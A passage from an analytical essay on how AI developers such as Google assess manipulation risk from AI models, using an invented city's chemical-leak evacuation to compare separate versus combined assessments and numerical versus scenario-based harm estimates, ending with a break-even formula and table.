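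Those are two separate findings, and the first is more relevant to the threshold because Google defines added harm relative to a world without generative AI. A comparison with earlier models can be falsely reassuring. If the effect on departures grew by 10% with each new model, a trial might never detect the difference between one model and the next, but the fifth model's effect would be about 46% larger than the first's.

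Google chose which areas to test partly by asking its own experts where severe harm was most likely. Akbulut and colleagues' results differed so much between areas that a negative result for food supplements is weak evidence about evacuation orders.

More recent reports give manipulation a good deal of space. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 14 pages on manipulation, including sections on threat models and external testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on it. Both companies assess manipulation separately from CBRN threats and cyber attacks.

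Separate assessments can miss harm that arises only in combination. In the invented city, an assessor of chemical risks would count the 1,000 injuries from the leak and the ordinary public reaction to it. An assessor of manipulation might test the same false messages on a quiet day, when the roads have plenty of room, and find no injuries. If the leak and the messages coincide, the average is about 1,280 injuries, and the extra 280 appear in neither assessment. Google's definition of CBRN risk includes help with carrying out an attack, so its assessors could count the messages there, but only if they wrote a scenario that includes them.

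### Numbers or scenarios

Google estimates harm numerically for some risks but not others, and there are good arguments for both choices. It attempts numerical estimates for CBRN threats because even a rough magnitude helps it decide which scenarios deserve the most attention, though it admits that the estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little data. It does not model the harm from AI that speeds up AI research numerically, because the scenarios are abstract and have no precedent. Instead, it relies on an overall judgement about when a model needs stronger safeguards.

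AI-made messages in a chemical emergency fall between those cases. Forecasters have data on parts of the chain, because leaks, evacuations and false alarms have all happened many times. But there is no record of the whole chain, so any figure for it depends on assumptions like those in the invented city.

The main advantage of numbers is that other people can check them. Someone who thinks a reach of 30% is absurd can put in 5% and see what changes. The calculation also showed that road capacity and the number of people leaving anyway could matter more than the messages, which a discussion of persuasive AI would probably have missed. The main danger is that readers will remember the 40% and forget that a differently shaped distribution over the same ranges gave 84%. One guess can determine the headline figure of an otherwise detailed calculation, as it did in Giesecke and colleagues' dirty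 bomb model.

A scenario judgement avoids false precision and can include details that are hard to quantify, such as whether the local fire service has a trusted spokesperson. But an expert who calls severe harm "unlikely" could mean 2% or 30%, and nobody can later show that the expert was wrong. Vague terms cause particular trouble under precautionary rules. Google and OpenAI sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they cannot rule out that it has. Unless they decide in advance how low the probability must be to rule this out, the same evidence could justify either answer.

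Google's work on cyber risk combines the two approaches. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, split each into phases, and asked one or two specialists per case to estimate what each phase had cost. Google itself then estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. Assessors could study past chemical leaks the same way. For Graniteville, they could ask a traffic engineer how many more cars the roads would have held, and an emergency manager how quickly officials could have denied a false order.

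Where the inputs are too uncertain for a credible distribution, an assessor can work backwards from the failure and ask how persuasive the messages would have to be to cause it:

break-even effect = spare places / (population × reach × social multiplier)

With 5,000 spare places, a population of 950,000 and a social multiplier of 1.73, the results are:

| Reach | Increase in departures needed to jam the roads |
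|---|---|
| 1% | 30 percentage points |
| 5.5% | 5.5 percentage points |
| 30% | 1 percentage point |

To cause a jam at 1% reach, the messages would have to far exceed the best average result for petition signing, 19.7 points, so assessors could reasonably call a jam unlikely. At 30%, almost any message that had an effect would be enough. Further tests of the model's persuasiveness would then add little, and the city would do better to secure its alert system and find more road space. A more accurate measurement of how people respond would be likely to change the decision only at a reach between these, around 5%.
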